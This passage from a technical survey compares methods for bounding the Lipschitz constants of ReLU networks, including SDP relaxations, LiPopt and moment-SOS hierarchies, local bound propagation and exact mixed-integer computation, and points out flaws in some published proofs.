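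These ratios probably overstate the gain, because the ℓ∞ bounds cover only the output for the digit 8, while the ℓ2 bounds appear to cover the joint change in all ten outputs, which can be larger. Comparing networks of the same design under different training is more reliable, because the mismatch affects both networks' ratios. Pauli and colleagues report ten such pairs, with up to seven hidden layers. In one pair, a reported ℓ2 upper bound is below the sampled lower bound, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong. In the other nine, the ratio was 1.8 to 2.9 after standard training and 2.1 to 4.5 after training against ℓ∞ attacks. In each of these nine pairs, it was 5% to 62% higher after ℓ∞ training. This fits the expectation that ℓ∞ training makes gradients more uneven.

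The same experiments show how badly the direct norm product does at depth. For the network with 17 hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained against ℓ2 attacks, the bounds were:

| Bound | Value |
|---|---|
| Direct norm product | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Converted ℓ2 norm product | 2.1 × 10⁶ |
| Converted SDP | 680,000 |
| Direct SDP | 197,000 |
| Sampled lower bound | 686 |

The direct SDP gives the tightest upper bound here, but that bound is 287 times the sampled value. The norm product converted from ℓ2 is tighter than the direct ℓ∞ norm product by a factor of about ten billion.

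### What limits the size of the network

The dual matrix has one row for the constant term, one for each input and one for each neuron. A CIFAR-10 network therefore needs 3,073 rows for the constant term and inputs alone, and LipSDP's solver ran out of memory at 4,021 rows.

Splitting the matrix into smaller ones makes deep networks easier to bound. Pauli and colleagues bounded the network with 17 hidden layers in 331 seconds on a laptop, because their MaxMin constraints let them separate the matrix into one block per layer. The ReLU constraints contain products of aⱼ and bⱼ, which link neighbouring layers, so the matrix cannot be separated in the same way.

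Another option is LipDiff's penalty method, which Pauli and colleagues expect could be adapted to their programs. The method requires a known upper limit on the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The ℓ∞ box provides this limit because bounding the change in each input also bounds the change in each neuron.

Semidefinite relaxations remain difficult to apply to large networks. In 2025, Syed and Hu described methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than the norm product, though in 2026 Kuang and colleagues still called semidefinite programming a leading efficient approach to Lipschitz verification. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2020) uses a hierarchy of larger SDPs to bound the true constant, including on local regions.

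### HiQ-Lip and the need for an upper bound

He and Xiao (2025), in *HiQ-Lip*, report ℓ∞ estimates close to GeoLIP's but computed in less time. Their method searches for good signs directly. It merges rows and columns of the sign problem until it is small enough for a quantum optimiser with 100 qubits, which they simulated on an ordinary computer. It then undoes the merging in stages, improving the signs at each one. On a network with 256 hidden neurons, it returned 448.89 in 45 seconds, while GeoLIP returned 449.60 in 99 seconds.

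They state that these values are guaranteed upper bounds, but their proof has a sign error. The method minimises H = −Σ Aᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ over the signs xᵢ and yⱼ. The proof is right that an imperfect search returns a value of H no lower than the minimum. But the bound is minus the minimum of H, so such a search gives an estimate that is too low.

Some of the values are nevertheless above the exact formal constant. On the network with eight neurons, for example, the value is 127.96 and the constant is 112.04. This is probably because the method lets each neuron's variable be −1 or 1 instead of 0 or 1. The exact maximum of that problem is an upper bound on K, but a heuristic search can stop at any value below the maximum, including one below K. With 128 neurons, HiQ-Lip gave 329.33 and GeoLIP gave 338.20. The lower number could be a tighter bound or an invalid one, and we can't determine which from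 the method.

For deeper networks, He and Xiao multiply the ∞-to-1 norms of successive layers and divide by 2ᵏ⁻¹, where k is the number of hidden layers. The result can be smaller than the true Lipschitz constant even if every norm is exact. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x)) has two hidden layers with all weights equal to 1, and its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the formula gives ½. A second version divides by a further factor, chosen to bring the results closer to GeoLIP's, but there is no proof that it gives an upper bound. HiQ-Lip can be used for quick estimates, but a certified radius needs a proven upper bound, such as the one from GeoLIP's dual program.

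## Bounds from polynomial optimisation

The SDP gives a bound of 2.41 for the two-neuron network, whose formal constant is 2. A linear program can give exactly 2. It is derived by writing the formal constant as the maximum of a polynomial over a box. LiPopt, the method of Latorre and colleagues, is based on this formulation.

### The formal constant as a polynomial

The ℓ1 norm of a vector g is the largest value of t·g over all t with entries between −1 and 1. Applying this to the gradient product gives

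K = max t·(W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ ⋯ Dₖ Wₖ₊₁ᵀ),

where the maximum is over all such t and over all slopes between 0 and 1. The vector t is the direction in which the input moves. Multiplied out over paths, as for K3, the expression becomes a polynomial p. Each term is a path's product of weights and slopes, times the entry of t for the input where the path starts. With k hidden layers, every term therefore has degree k + 1, and no variable appears squared. For the two-neuron network,

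p = t₁(s₁ − s₂) + t₂(s₁ + s₂).

Latorre and colleagues derive this for differentiable activations such as ELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. ReLU's slopes also lie between 0 and 1, so the bounds hold for ReLU networks too.

### Certificates made of products

A number λ is an upper bound on K exactly when λ − p is never negative on the box. We can prove this by writing λ − p as a sum of terms that are clearly non-negative. On the box, s, 1 − s, 1 + t and 1 − t are non-negative for every slope s and every entry t of the direction, and so are all their products. For the two-neuron network,

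2 − p = (1 − s₁)(1 + t₁) + s₁(1 − t₂) + (1 − s₂)(1 − t₁) + s₂(1 − t₂),

which we can check by multiplying out the right side. This proves the bound of 2, and no lower bound is valid.

The same identity shows why the SDP bound is too large. The SDP's optimal unit vectors give t₁ = 0 and s₁ = 0.854, but they give 0.354 instead of 0 for the product s₁t₁. With these values, (1 − s₁)(1 + t₁) is −0.207, which no actual slope and direction could produce. The term (1 − s₂)(1 − t₁) has the same value, and the other two terms are 0. The four terms sum to −0.41, and the SDP bound is too large by exactly this amount. Requiring each term to be nonnegative would lower the bound to 2.

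To find certificates automatically, LiPopt sets a maximum degree q and gives an unknown non-negative weight to every product of at most q factors. The weighted sum must equal λ − p, so each monomial must have the same coefficient on both sides. These equations are linear in λ and the weights, so minimising λ is a linear program. Any non-negative weights that satisfy the equations give a valid bound, even if the solver has not reached the optimum. LiPopt-3 is the program with q = 3.

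Products of at most q factors cannot produce a monomial of degree above q. Since p has degree k + 1, the equations have no solution unless q is at least k + 1, the number of weight matrices. Latorre and colleagues call this number the depth.

Raising q can only tighten the bound, because every certificate of degree q is still available at degree q + 1. Krivine proved in 1964 that every polynomial strictly positive on a box has such a certificate of some finite degree, so the bounds converge to the formal constant. For quadratic polynomials without squared variables, which arise with one hidden layer, Laurent and Sun (2013) note in *Handelman's hierarchy for the maximum stable set problem* that the bound is exact once q equals the number of variables. At that degree, each corner of the box has a product that is positive there and zero at every other corner, so the program amounts to trying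 all the corners. An MNIST network with only eight hidden neurons already has 792 variables, but only the lowest few degrees are feasible in practice.

### How sparse connections shrink the program

For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, Latorre and colleagues count about 1.5 million products at degree 2 and 930 million at degree 3. Wang and colleagues projected that LiPopt-3 would need at least 200 hours to compute a single bound for a network with only eight fully connected hidden neurons.

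Networks with few connections need far fewer products. Every path passes through exactly one neuron in the last hidden layer, so p splits into one part per neuron in that layer. Each part involves only that neuron's slope and the variables on paths leading to it. LiPopt uses only products whose variables come from the same part. If each of the 100 neurons has 20 inputs, a part has 21 variables and at most 14,190 products of degree 3 or less. The whole program then has at most about 1.4 million products instead of 930 million.

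In convolutional networks, each neuron depends on a small patch of the previous layer and on wider patches of earlier layers. If the number of channels is fixed, the number of variables in a part grows with the cube of the depth. In networks with irregular connections, it can grow exponentially with depth, although shared connections often keep it smaller.

Convergence to the formal constant requires the parts to overlap in a regular way. Fully connected networks meet this condition, but pruned networks may not. The bounds are still valid without it, but raising the degree may not bring them all the way down to the formal constant.

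### LiPopt on random and pruned networks

Latorre and colleagues first tested random networks with one or two hidden layers and a limited number of connections per neuron. They compared each bound with the largest gradient norm at 50,000 sampled inputs. LiPopt was competitive with an SDP at the lowest possible degree, especially with two hidden layers, and was tighter in every configuration at one degree higher. The SDP's running time depended only on the size of the network, while LiPopt's depended heavily on the number of connections. When the network grew but the connections per neuron did not, LiPopt became faster and tighter than the SDP.

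They then trained an MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, set the smallest weights to zero and trained the rest further. This removed 95% of the weights without lowering test accuracy. The bounds for the digit 8 were:

| Method | Value | Ratio to sampled lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled lower bound | 84.2 | 1 |
| LiPopt-4 | 88.3 | 1.05 |
| LiPopt-3 | 94.6 | 1.12 |
| SDP | 98.8 | 1.17 |
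| Norm product K* | 691.5 | 8.21 |

The true constant is at least 84.2, so the LiPopt-4 bound exceeds it by at most 5%. All three optimisation methods do well here, but on Wang and colleagues' fully connected network with two hidden layers, the direct SDP bound was 1.70 times the sampled value.

The paper gives little evidence about conversion beyond the random networks with one hidden layer, whose converted LipSDP bounds were too large to plot. For the MNIST network, Latorre and colleagues left out the converted bound because they say the input dimension is too large for it to be competitive. They give no value, so we cannot tell how much worse than 98.8 it would have been. Pruning may well make gradients more uneven, which increases the conversion loss, but on fully connected MNIST networks the converted LipSDP bound was only 1.22 to 1.33 times the direct SDP bound.

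### Adding the input to the polynomial problem

Chen and colleagues use the same polynomial but add constraints that tie each slope to the input. If z is the value entering a ReLU, including its bias, and s is the slope, they require

s(s − 1) = 0 and (s − ½)z ≥ 0.

The equation forces s to be 0 or 1, and the inequality makes it 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. Similar constraints describe the ReLU's output, which is the input to the next layer. The task is then to bound the true Lipschitz constant instead of the formal one.

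They call this an exact formulation of the ReLU's derivative, which is correct for a single neuron. But when z = 0, the constraints allow both slopes, so the maximum can exceed the true constant if several neurons are at their kinks at the same input. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, and its gradient is s₁ + s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two neurons. At x = 0 both slopes may be 1, so the polynomial problem has maximum 2, although the true constant is 1. In a network without biases, every neuron is at its kink at the origin, so the new constraints allow every activation pattern there, and the maximum over any region containing the origin is the formal constant. With one hidden layer and generic biases, this does not happen, because every combination of slopes allowed where kinks cross also occurs at nearby inputs.

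To bound the maximum, they use sums of squares instead of products. A sum of squares of polynomials is never negative, so λ is an upper bound if

λ − p = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + ⋯,

where each σᵢ is a sum of squares and each gᵢ is a constraint of the form gᵢ ≥ 0. Limiting the degree turns the search into an SDP, and raising the limit gives a sequence of tighter SDPs known as Lasserre's hierarchy. With one hidden layer and free slopes, its first order is the direct SDP of the previous section. The second order needs a matrix with one row for each monomial of degree 2 or less. For 784 inputs and 100 neurons, that is about 392,000 rows before adding any variables for the input itself.

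Their method, HR-2, is a compromise that makes z a separate variable and applies second-order constraints only to pairs of variables, such as a neuron's slope and its z, which need matrices of just six rows. One large first-order matrix covers all the variables. The equations that link z to the previous layer are imposed only in a weakened form, which can only raise the maximum, so the results are still upper bounds. A variant, HR-1, uses first-order constraints for the pairs as well. For numerical reasons, their "global" bounds cover only inputs with entries between −10 and 10.

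Chen and colleagues compared HR-2 with LiPopt on random networks with 80 inputs and one hidden layer of 80 neurons. Both papers call the number that controls the connections "sparsity", but a higher value means a denser network. These are the results for a single network at each setting:

| Sparsity setting | Sampled lower bound | HR-2 | LiPopt-3 | LiPopt-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.45 (3 s) | 1.55 (2 s) | 1.43 (128 s) |
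| 40 | 1.56 | 2.05 (8 s) | 2.86 (10 s) | out of memory |
| 60 | 1.65 | 2.41 (9 s) | 3.85 (21 s) | out of memory |
| 80 | 1.86 | 2.68 (10 s) | 4.68 (71 s) | out of memory |

As the network becomes denser, the LiPopt-3 bound rises from 1.5 to 2.5 times the sampled value, while the HR-2 bound stays between 1.3 and 1.5 times. On these random networks, the first-order relaxation gave nearly the same global bounds as HR-2 in less time, so HR-2's advantage over LiPopt-3 comes mainly from using an SDP and very little from the second-order constraints. The memory limit in these experiments was that of a laptop with 8 GB.

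Those constraints helped more on a trained MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. HR-2 gave a bound of 14.56 in 3.4 hours, while the first-order relaxation gave 17.85 in 48 minutes and LiPopt-3 ran out of memory. The sampled lower bound was 9.69. *A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization* (Chen, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) applied second-order constraints to chosen subsets of up to eight variables. On a random network with 10 hidden neurons, this closed the whole gap between the first-order bound and the best known value. With 40 neurons, it closed only 17% of the gap and took ten times as long as the first-order relaxation.

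With two hidden layers, the polynomial p is cubic, and the SDP needs an extra small matrix for each cubic term. A network with 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10 neurons can need 16,000 of these matrices. At a sparsity setting of 40, LiPopt-3 gave an upper bound of 1.68 in 5 seconds, HR-1 gave 1.16 in 166 seconds, and LiPopt-4 gave 0.85 in almost eight hours. The sampled lower bound was 0.48.

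### Certified predictions

Chen and colleagues also compared certificates on a network with 80 inputs and 80 hidden neurons, trained to separate points near a sphere of radius 1 from points near a sphere of radius 2. They computed one constant for a large box and used it to certify a million random points inside. The shares certified were:

| ε | HR-2 | LiPopt-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87.5% | 69.0% |
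| 0.02 | 75.0% | 37.8% |
| 0.03 | 62.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.05 | 37.2% | 0% |

Each method used a single constant, so the share of points it certified depends only on ε times that constant. LiPopt-3 certified about as many points at ε = 0.02 as HR-2 at ε = 0.05, so its constant must have been about 2.5 times as large. Because of this difference, HR-2 certified most of the points at ε = 0.03, while LiPopt-3 certified almost none.

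For the MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, Chen and colleagues bounded the difference between the logits for each of the 45 pairs of digits. At ε = 0.1, these bounds certified 67.6% of the test images, compared with 65% for the method of Raghunathan and colleagues, who trained the network. Chen and colleagues count an image as certified if its prediction is stable, even if it is wrong, so the 67.6% is not a certified accuracy.

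### Why the rankings disagree

Latorre and colleagues found that linear programs gave tighter bounds than an SDP. Chen and colleagues found that the linear program LiPopt-3 gave looser bounds than an SDP on all but the smallest or sparsest networks, and Wang and colleagues found the same for LiPopt-2 on fully connected networks. These results are compatible because the experiments used relaxations of different degrees and networks of different densities and depths.

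No general rule determines whether LiPopt-2 or the first-order SDP gives the tighter bound. When Laurent and Sun describe Lasserre's SDPs as stronger than the linear programs, they are referring to the hierarchy as a whole. LiPopt-2 gives a tighter bound on the two-neuron network because the first-order SDP does not include the inequalities that LiPopt-2 gets from multiplying pairs of constraints.

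At its lowest degree, LiPopt is never looser than K4, the best of the closed-form bounds. This can be shown by writing each slope as ½(1 + r), with r between −1 and 1. The polynomial then splits into 2ᵏ groups of terms, which match the 2ᵏ norms in K4. Every product of t and r variables in these groups lies between −1 and 1, and a certificate of degree k + 1 can prove these limits.

But LiPopt's bounds also cannot fall below a certain fraction of K3, the sum of the absolute path products. The degree-2 linear program constrains only two variables at a time. With one hidden layer, let Aᵢⱼ be the path product from input i through neuron j. Suppose each tᵢ is 1 or −1 and each slope sⱼ is 0 or 1, with equal probability, and that tᵢ has the same sign as Aᵢⱼ when sⱼ = 1 and the opposite sign when sⱼ = 0. Any single pair can behave this way, so the program cannot exclude it, even though all the pairs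 together usually cannot. The average of Aᵢⱼtᵢsⱼ is then ½|Aᵢⱼ|, and these averages sum to K3/2, so LiPopt-2 can never give a bound below K3/2. If we halve the correlation between tᵢ and the slopes, the same construction satisfies every constraint on three or four variables, so LiPopt-3 and LiPopt-4 can never give a bound below K3/4.

This floor is high on dense networks, where many positive and negative paths cancel. For the random Gaussian network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, K3 is about 49,900, so the floor is about 25,000 for LiPopt-2 and 12,500 for LiPopt-3 and LiPopt-4. Converting the ℓ2 norm product gives 10,600, and the direct SDP bound is never larger than that. Even with unlimited memory, raising the degree to 4 would not make LiPopt competitive on this network.

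K3 doesn't account for cancellation, and sparse networks have less of it, so K3 is closer to the formal constant on them. If each input feeds only one neuron in a single hidden layer, K3 equals the formal constant and LiPopt-2 is exact. Latorre and colleagues' pruned MNIST network is between this case and a dense network. If pruning removed the same share of weights everywhere, each pixel kept about 15 of its 300 connections. The network's sparsity also made LiPopt feasible at degree 4.

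For deeper networks, comparisons also depend on which SDP is used. With one hidden layer, Latorre and colleagues' SDP is the same as GeoLIP's. With two, theirs adds a variable for each product of a slope in one hidden layer and a slope in the other, while GeoLIP uses one constraint per neuron. We therefore cannot infer from the SDP value of 98.8 on the pruned network what GeoLIP would give there.

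LiPopt's minimum degree rises with every hidden layer. Wang and colleagues' network with seven hidden layers of 64 neurons would need degree 8 and, without sparsity, more than 10²² products. GeoLIP could compute a loose bound for that network in minutes. Chen and colleagues' hierarchy targets the true Lipschitz constant, which is NP-hard to approximate within any factor for networks with two or more hidden layers. Unless P = NP, no fixed order of the hierarchy can therefore guarantee a bound within a given factor of the constant for all such networks.

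## Local bounds and exact computation

In a small box around one input, many neurons cannot switch on or off because their pre-activations keep the same sign throughout the box. Only the other neurons add to the number of possible activation patterns. A Lipschitz bound for the box can therefore be far below the global bound and take much less work to compute.

### Intervals for neurons and gradients

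The simplest local method carries intervals through the network, first forwards and then backwards. For the box of inputs within ℓ∞ distance ε of x₀, the values entering the first hidden layer lie in intervals centred at W₁x₀ + b₁. Each neuron's interval has radius ε times the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights. Applying ReLU to both ends of the interval gives the range of the neuron's output, and the same steps with the next weight matrix give the intervals for the next layer.

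A neuron stays on if its input interval is entirely positive and off if the interval is entirely negative. If the interval contains zero, the neuron is undecided and its slope may be 0 or 1.

The backward pass bounds the derivative of the output with respect to each neuron, starting from the output weights. If a neuron is on, the interval for its derivative passes back unchanged. If it is off, the interval becomes 0, and if it is undecided, the interval is widened to include 0. Multiplying by the weights then gives intervals for the previous layer. At the input, we take the largest absolute value in the interval for each partial derivative. The sum of these values is an upper bound on the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

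The two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has gradient (s₁ − s₂, s₁ + s₂). In the box of radius 0.5 around (−2, 0), both neurons' inputs lie between −3 and −1, so both neurons are off and the bound is 0, which is exact. Around the origin, both neurons are undecided at any radius. The first derivative then lies between −1 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2, so the bound is 3, although the true local constant is 2. K4 is also 3. With one hidden layer, one output and every neuron undecided, the interval bound always equals K4, because both are computed by optimizing the slopes separately for each input coordinate.

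The intervals also widen with depth because each layer multiplies the radii by the absolute values of its weights, as in the calculation of K3. If every neuron stayed on, the output radius would be ε times K3, so even a small box can leave many neurons undecided in the later layers.

Weng and colleagues introduced Fast-Lip, a method of this kind, in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018). Its work per layer is similar to the matrix products in a forward pass. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes Fast-Lip's gradient computation as interval arithmetic combined with the chain rule, and Jordan and Dimakis show that propagating intervals reproduces it.

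### Keeping more of the gradient's structure

Intervals don't capture how one neuron's slope affects several derivatives at once. Later methods keep more of this information. In *RecurJac* (2018), Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh bound the derivatives recursively. Their method coincides with Fast-Lip for one hidden layer of ReLUs, so it improves on Fast-Lip only in deeper networks.

Let J be the derivative with respect to the output of an undecided neuron, and let s be the neuron's slope. If J cannot be negative, the product Js lies between 0 and J. RecurJac keeps J in this bound instead of replacing it with its largest value. Since J is itself a weighted sum over the next layer, positive and negative weights can partly cancel before RecurJac chooses that layer's slopes. If J may have either sign, RecurJac uses only J's interval.

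Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, improve this last case. If J lies between L < 0 and U > 0, then Js is at most max(J, 0). The straight line that rises from 0 at J = L to U at J = U lies above this, which gives

Js ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L).

A similar line bounds Js from below. Both bounds are linear in J, so the algorithm can substitute the next layer's expression for J and continue until it reaches the output weights, which are constants. Shi and colleagues prove that no other lines give tighter bounds at any point between L and U. For L = −1.5 and U = 1.5, the two lines are 1.5 apart, while RecurJac's interval is 3 wide. Shi and colleagues also use lines to bound the absolute values in the ℓ1 norm, where RecurJac uses constants.

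The box of radius 0.5 around (1, 1) shows the benefit of the linear method on the two-neuron network. The first neuron is on and the second is undecided, so the gradient is (1 − s₂, 1 + s₂). Bounding each derivative separately with intervals gives 1 + 2 = 3. But neither derivative can be negative, so the ℓ1 norm is (1 − s₂) + (1 + s₂). The s₂ terms cancel, and the linear method gives the exact value of 2.

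Around the origin, the linear method also gives 3, because the first component of the gradient can have either sign there. Branch and bound can tighten this bound. It picks an undecided neuron, bounds the "on" and "off" cases separately, and keeps the larger result. If the first neuron is on, the gradient is (1 − s₂, 1 + s₂) and the bound is 2. If it is off, the gradient is (−s₂, s₂) and the bound is also 2, so one split is enough to prove the exact constant. With plain intervals, the first case would still give 3 and need a second split.

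LipBaB, a 2021 method by Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, uses plain intervals in its branch and bound. Shi and colleagues use their own linear bounds instead. They always split the cases with the largest current bounds, and split them on the neuron whose relaxation seems to loosen the bound most. The search can stop at any time and still return a valid bound.

LiPopt can compute local bounds too. The slopes in its polynomial range over a box, and interval propagation can shrink that box. A neuron that cannot switch becomes a constant, which also reduces the number of products in the linear program. Around (1, 1), the polynomial is t₁(1 − s₂) + t₂(1 + s₂), and

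2 − t₁(1 − s₂) − t₂(1 + s₂) = (1 − s₂)(1 − t₁) + (1 + s₂)(1 − t₂)

proves the bound of 2.

### Tightness and running time

Shi and colleagues compared the methods on a network with 16 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and 10 outputs, trained on synthetic data. The table gives bounds on the local ℓ∞ constant, with times in seconds:

| Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
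| Exact computation | 15.49 (8) | 15.71 (404) | timed out | timed out |
| Linear bounds, branch and bound | 15.49 (5) | 15.82 (14) | 16.30 (14) | 32.70 (60) |
| Linear bounds alone | 15.49 (4) | 16.00 (5) | 17.45 (6) | 40.34 (6) |
| RecurJac | 15.49 (19) | 16.17 (18) | 20.25 (17) | 65.28 (18) |
| LipBaB | 15.49 (3) | 17.13 (60) | 30.59 (63) | 56.03 (60) |
| Converted LipSDP | 27.27 (93) | 27.27 (93) | 27.27 (93) | 27.27 (93) |
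| Norm product | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 |

At the smallest radius, every local method gives the exact constant. As the box grows, the local bounds rise at very different rates, while the converted LipSDP bound stays the same. The LipSDP bound is 67% above the best local bound at ε = 0.1, but it is tighter than every local bound in the table at ε = 0.2, where RecurJac's bound is nearly twice the norm product. A global bound is valid on every box, so it makes sense to compute one as well and keep the smaller value.

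The linear bounds compare better on deeper networks. On a network with seven hidden layers of 32 neurons, branch and bound reached a bound of 30.32 in a minute, while converted LipSDP took half an hour to give 49.00. The norm product gave 181 and RecurJac gave 195.

On image classifiers, Shi and colleagues averaged the bounds over 100 test images. The convolutional networks in this table also have one fully connected hidden layer:

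| Network | Norm product | RecurJac | Linear bounds | Time for linear bounds (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 20 | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 |
| MNIST, two convolutions | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, two convolutions | 1.71 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutions | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 |
| TinyImageNet, two convolutions | 1.51 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 |
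| TinyImageNet, four convolutions | 87.1 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 |

A minute of branch and bound lowered the bound from 688 to 397 for the first network, but only from 5,473 to 5,459 for the convolutional MNIST network. The larger network probably has far more undecided neurons than the search can split in a minute.

Shi and colleagues do not state the radius of the boxes in these experiments, so the values are hard to relate to the usual tests at 2/255 or 8/255. The bounds are still too large for useful certificates on the CIFAR-10 networks, which were trained in the ordinary way. With a bound of 18,638 on each logit, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of 0.00027, about a fifteenth of one brightness step.

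The image experiments do not include converted bounds. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, the linear bound is 92 times smaller than the direct norm product, but that product is a weak baseline. On several MNIST networks, the converted ℓ2 norm product was much tighter than the direct one, so the linear bound's improvement over converted bounds may be far smaller than a factor of 92.

Bounds on individual derivatives can also show that the output always rises with a given input, by proving that the derivative stays positive. In a network that predicts income from census data, Shi and colleagues proved this for weekly working hours in 98% of 100 test cases, and for age in 40%. With RecurJac, the figures were 95% and 32%.

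### Exact constants from mixed-integer programs

Jordan and Dimakis compute the exact local constant with a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their method, LipMIP, includes the input x as a variable, so it considers only activation patterns that some input in the box produces.

Each undecided neuron gets a variable a that is 0 or 1. If the value z entering the neuron lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the constraints

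l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u·a

make a equal 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. The backward pass needs the product y = aJ, which is not linear. But if J lies between L ≤ 0 and U ≥ 0, four linear inequalities describe the product exactly:

L·a ≤ y ≤ U·a and J − U(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ J − L(1 − a).

The constraints force y to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal J when a = 1. The absolute values of the partial derivatives need similar constraints. The solver then maximises the sum of these absolute values.

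Interval propagation supplies the limits l, u, L and U and identifies the neurons that cannot switch, which need no integer variable. The constraints on a in the paper's appendix contain a mistake that excludes values of z between −1 and 0. The software does not seem to have this mistake, since the LipMIP and LipBaB results match to two decimals on three small networks that both solved exactly in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

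Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound. On networks trained on synthetic data, Jordan and Dimakis obtained a bound 70% too high after 15 seconds and one 9% too high after 51 seconds. Computing the exact value took 60 seconds. Each rival class needs a separate constant, and with 100 classes, computing these one by one took 98 seconds on average. Making the rival class a variable in the program took 6 seconds, but gives a single constant that has to cover all rivals.

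### Kinks and general position

As in Chen and colleagues' polynomial problem, the constraints allow both slopes at z = 0, which can make the program's answer too large.

Jordan and Dimakis exclude such cases by assuming that the network is in general position. This means that the set of inputs at which m given neurons are all at their kinks has dimension n − m, where n is the number of inputs. With two inputs, for example, the kink lines of two neurons may cross at a point, but no third line may pass through it. Under this condition, every gradient the program can produce at a kink is an average of nearby gradients, so the maximum is the true constant.

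They prove that networks violating the condition have measure zero among all choices of weights and biases. Networks without biases are an important exception. All their kinks meet at the origin, so any such network with more neurons than inputs violates the condition.

*MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (Sbihi, Jan and Couellan, 2024) bounds the true Lipschitz constant from both sides. Its program uses the constraint (a − ½)z ≥ 0, which allows either slope at a kink and gives an upper bound. Requiring (a − ½)z ≥ δ for some small δ > 0 excludes the kinks and gives a lower bound. For ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x), which equals x − 1, the upper bound is 2 and the lower bound is 1, the true value. In general position, the two bounds are equal once δ is small enough.

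A large δ can exclude part of the function's domain. For example, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) rises only between −1 and 1. If δ exceeds ½, no point in this region satisfies the constraints, and the lower bound drops from 1 to 0. Sbihi and colleagues cover the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms but report no experiments, so it is unclear whether their quadratic constraints make the search faster.

### Why the search can take exponential time

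Jordan and Dimakis also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the ℓ∞ constant within a factor of d^(1 − c) for any constant c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of satisfiability problems.

The proof turns a graph into a network. An independent set is a group of nodes with no edges between them, and the size of the largest one is extremely hard to approximate. The network has one input per node and clips each input to the range from −1 to 1. It also has one detector neuron per node, which turns on only if that node's input is close to 1 and the inputs of all its neighbours are close to −1.

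Two neighbouring detectors cannot be on together, because they require opposite values of the same inputs. The detectors that are on therefore form an independent set. The output weights allow each detector that is on to add 1 to the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, so the ℓ∞ constant equals the size of the largest independent set.

In practice, the running time depends heavily on the number of undecided neurons. On the synthetic network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, LipMIP took 8 seconds at ε = 0.01 and 404 seconds at ε = 0.05, and did not finish within 1,000 seconds at ε = 0.1. In their 2026 review, Luo and colleagues still present LipMIP as the method for computing exact ℓ1 and ℓ∞ constants. Work on exponential-time methods has continued. Kuang and colleagues list a branch-and-bound method from 2025 and a 2026 method by Biertümpfel and colleagues that combines branch and bound with SDPs.

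### Other bounds measured against exact values

Exact values show how loose the faster methods are. Jordan and Dimakis tested networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons that tell handwritten 1s from 7s, on boxes of radius 0.1. They also tested networks with 10 inputs on the whole cube of inputs between 0 and 1. The looseness relative to the true local ℓ∞ constant was:

| Method | 1s and 7s, ε = 0.1 | Synthetic data, whole cube |
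|---|---|---|
| LipMIP without whole-number constraints | 1.39 | 4.62 |
| Fast-Lip | 1.63 | 4.88 |
| Converted LipSDP | 2.14 | 1.39 |
| Converted ℓ2 norm product | 3.13 | 10.97 |

On the small boxes, both direct methods give tighter bounds than conversion from ℓ2. Fast-Lip took 0.002 seconds per box, LipSDP took 21 seconds, and the exact computation took 69 seconds. On the whole cube, where most neurons can presumably switch, Fast-Lip's bound is 3.5 times as loose as the converted LipSDP bound.

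The LipSDP figures may not be upper bounds, because Jordan and Dimakis used the version with constraints on pairs of neurons, which does not always give one. A valid version might be looser than the table suggests. Still, converting a global ℓ2 bound gave about twice the true local constant on the digits, even though the conversion factor was 28.

Exact values also helped them study effects of training that a loose bound could easily hide. On small networks with two inputs, the faster bounds became looser as training went on and as the networks grew wider, though the true constant rose only slightly with width. A penalty on squared weights gave a larger constant than training without a penalty, and adversarial training gave the smallest constant of the methods they tried.

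### What bounds lose by ignoring biases

Kuang and colleagues' networks, whose constant changes with the biases alone, show how large this loss can be. One of them has a single input and an even number d of hidden neurons:

f(x) = −ReLU(x + b₁) + ReLU(x + b₂) − ReLU(x + b₃) + ⋯ + ReLU(x + b_d).

If every bias is 1, the terms cancel, so the function is 0 everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, only the neurons with negative output weights are on between x = −1 and x = 1. The slope there is −d/2, so the constant is d/2.

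Both versions have the same weights, so a method that ignores biases returns the same bound for both, and that bound must be at least d/2 to be valid. K4 and the direct SDP give exactly d/2, the formal constant, and the norm product gives d. A tighter relaxation of the formal problem cannot help, because the formal constant itself grows with the width even when the true constant is 0. Kuang and colleagues point out that such losses can multiply across layers and grow exponentially with depth.

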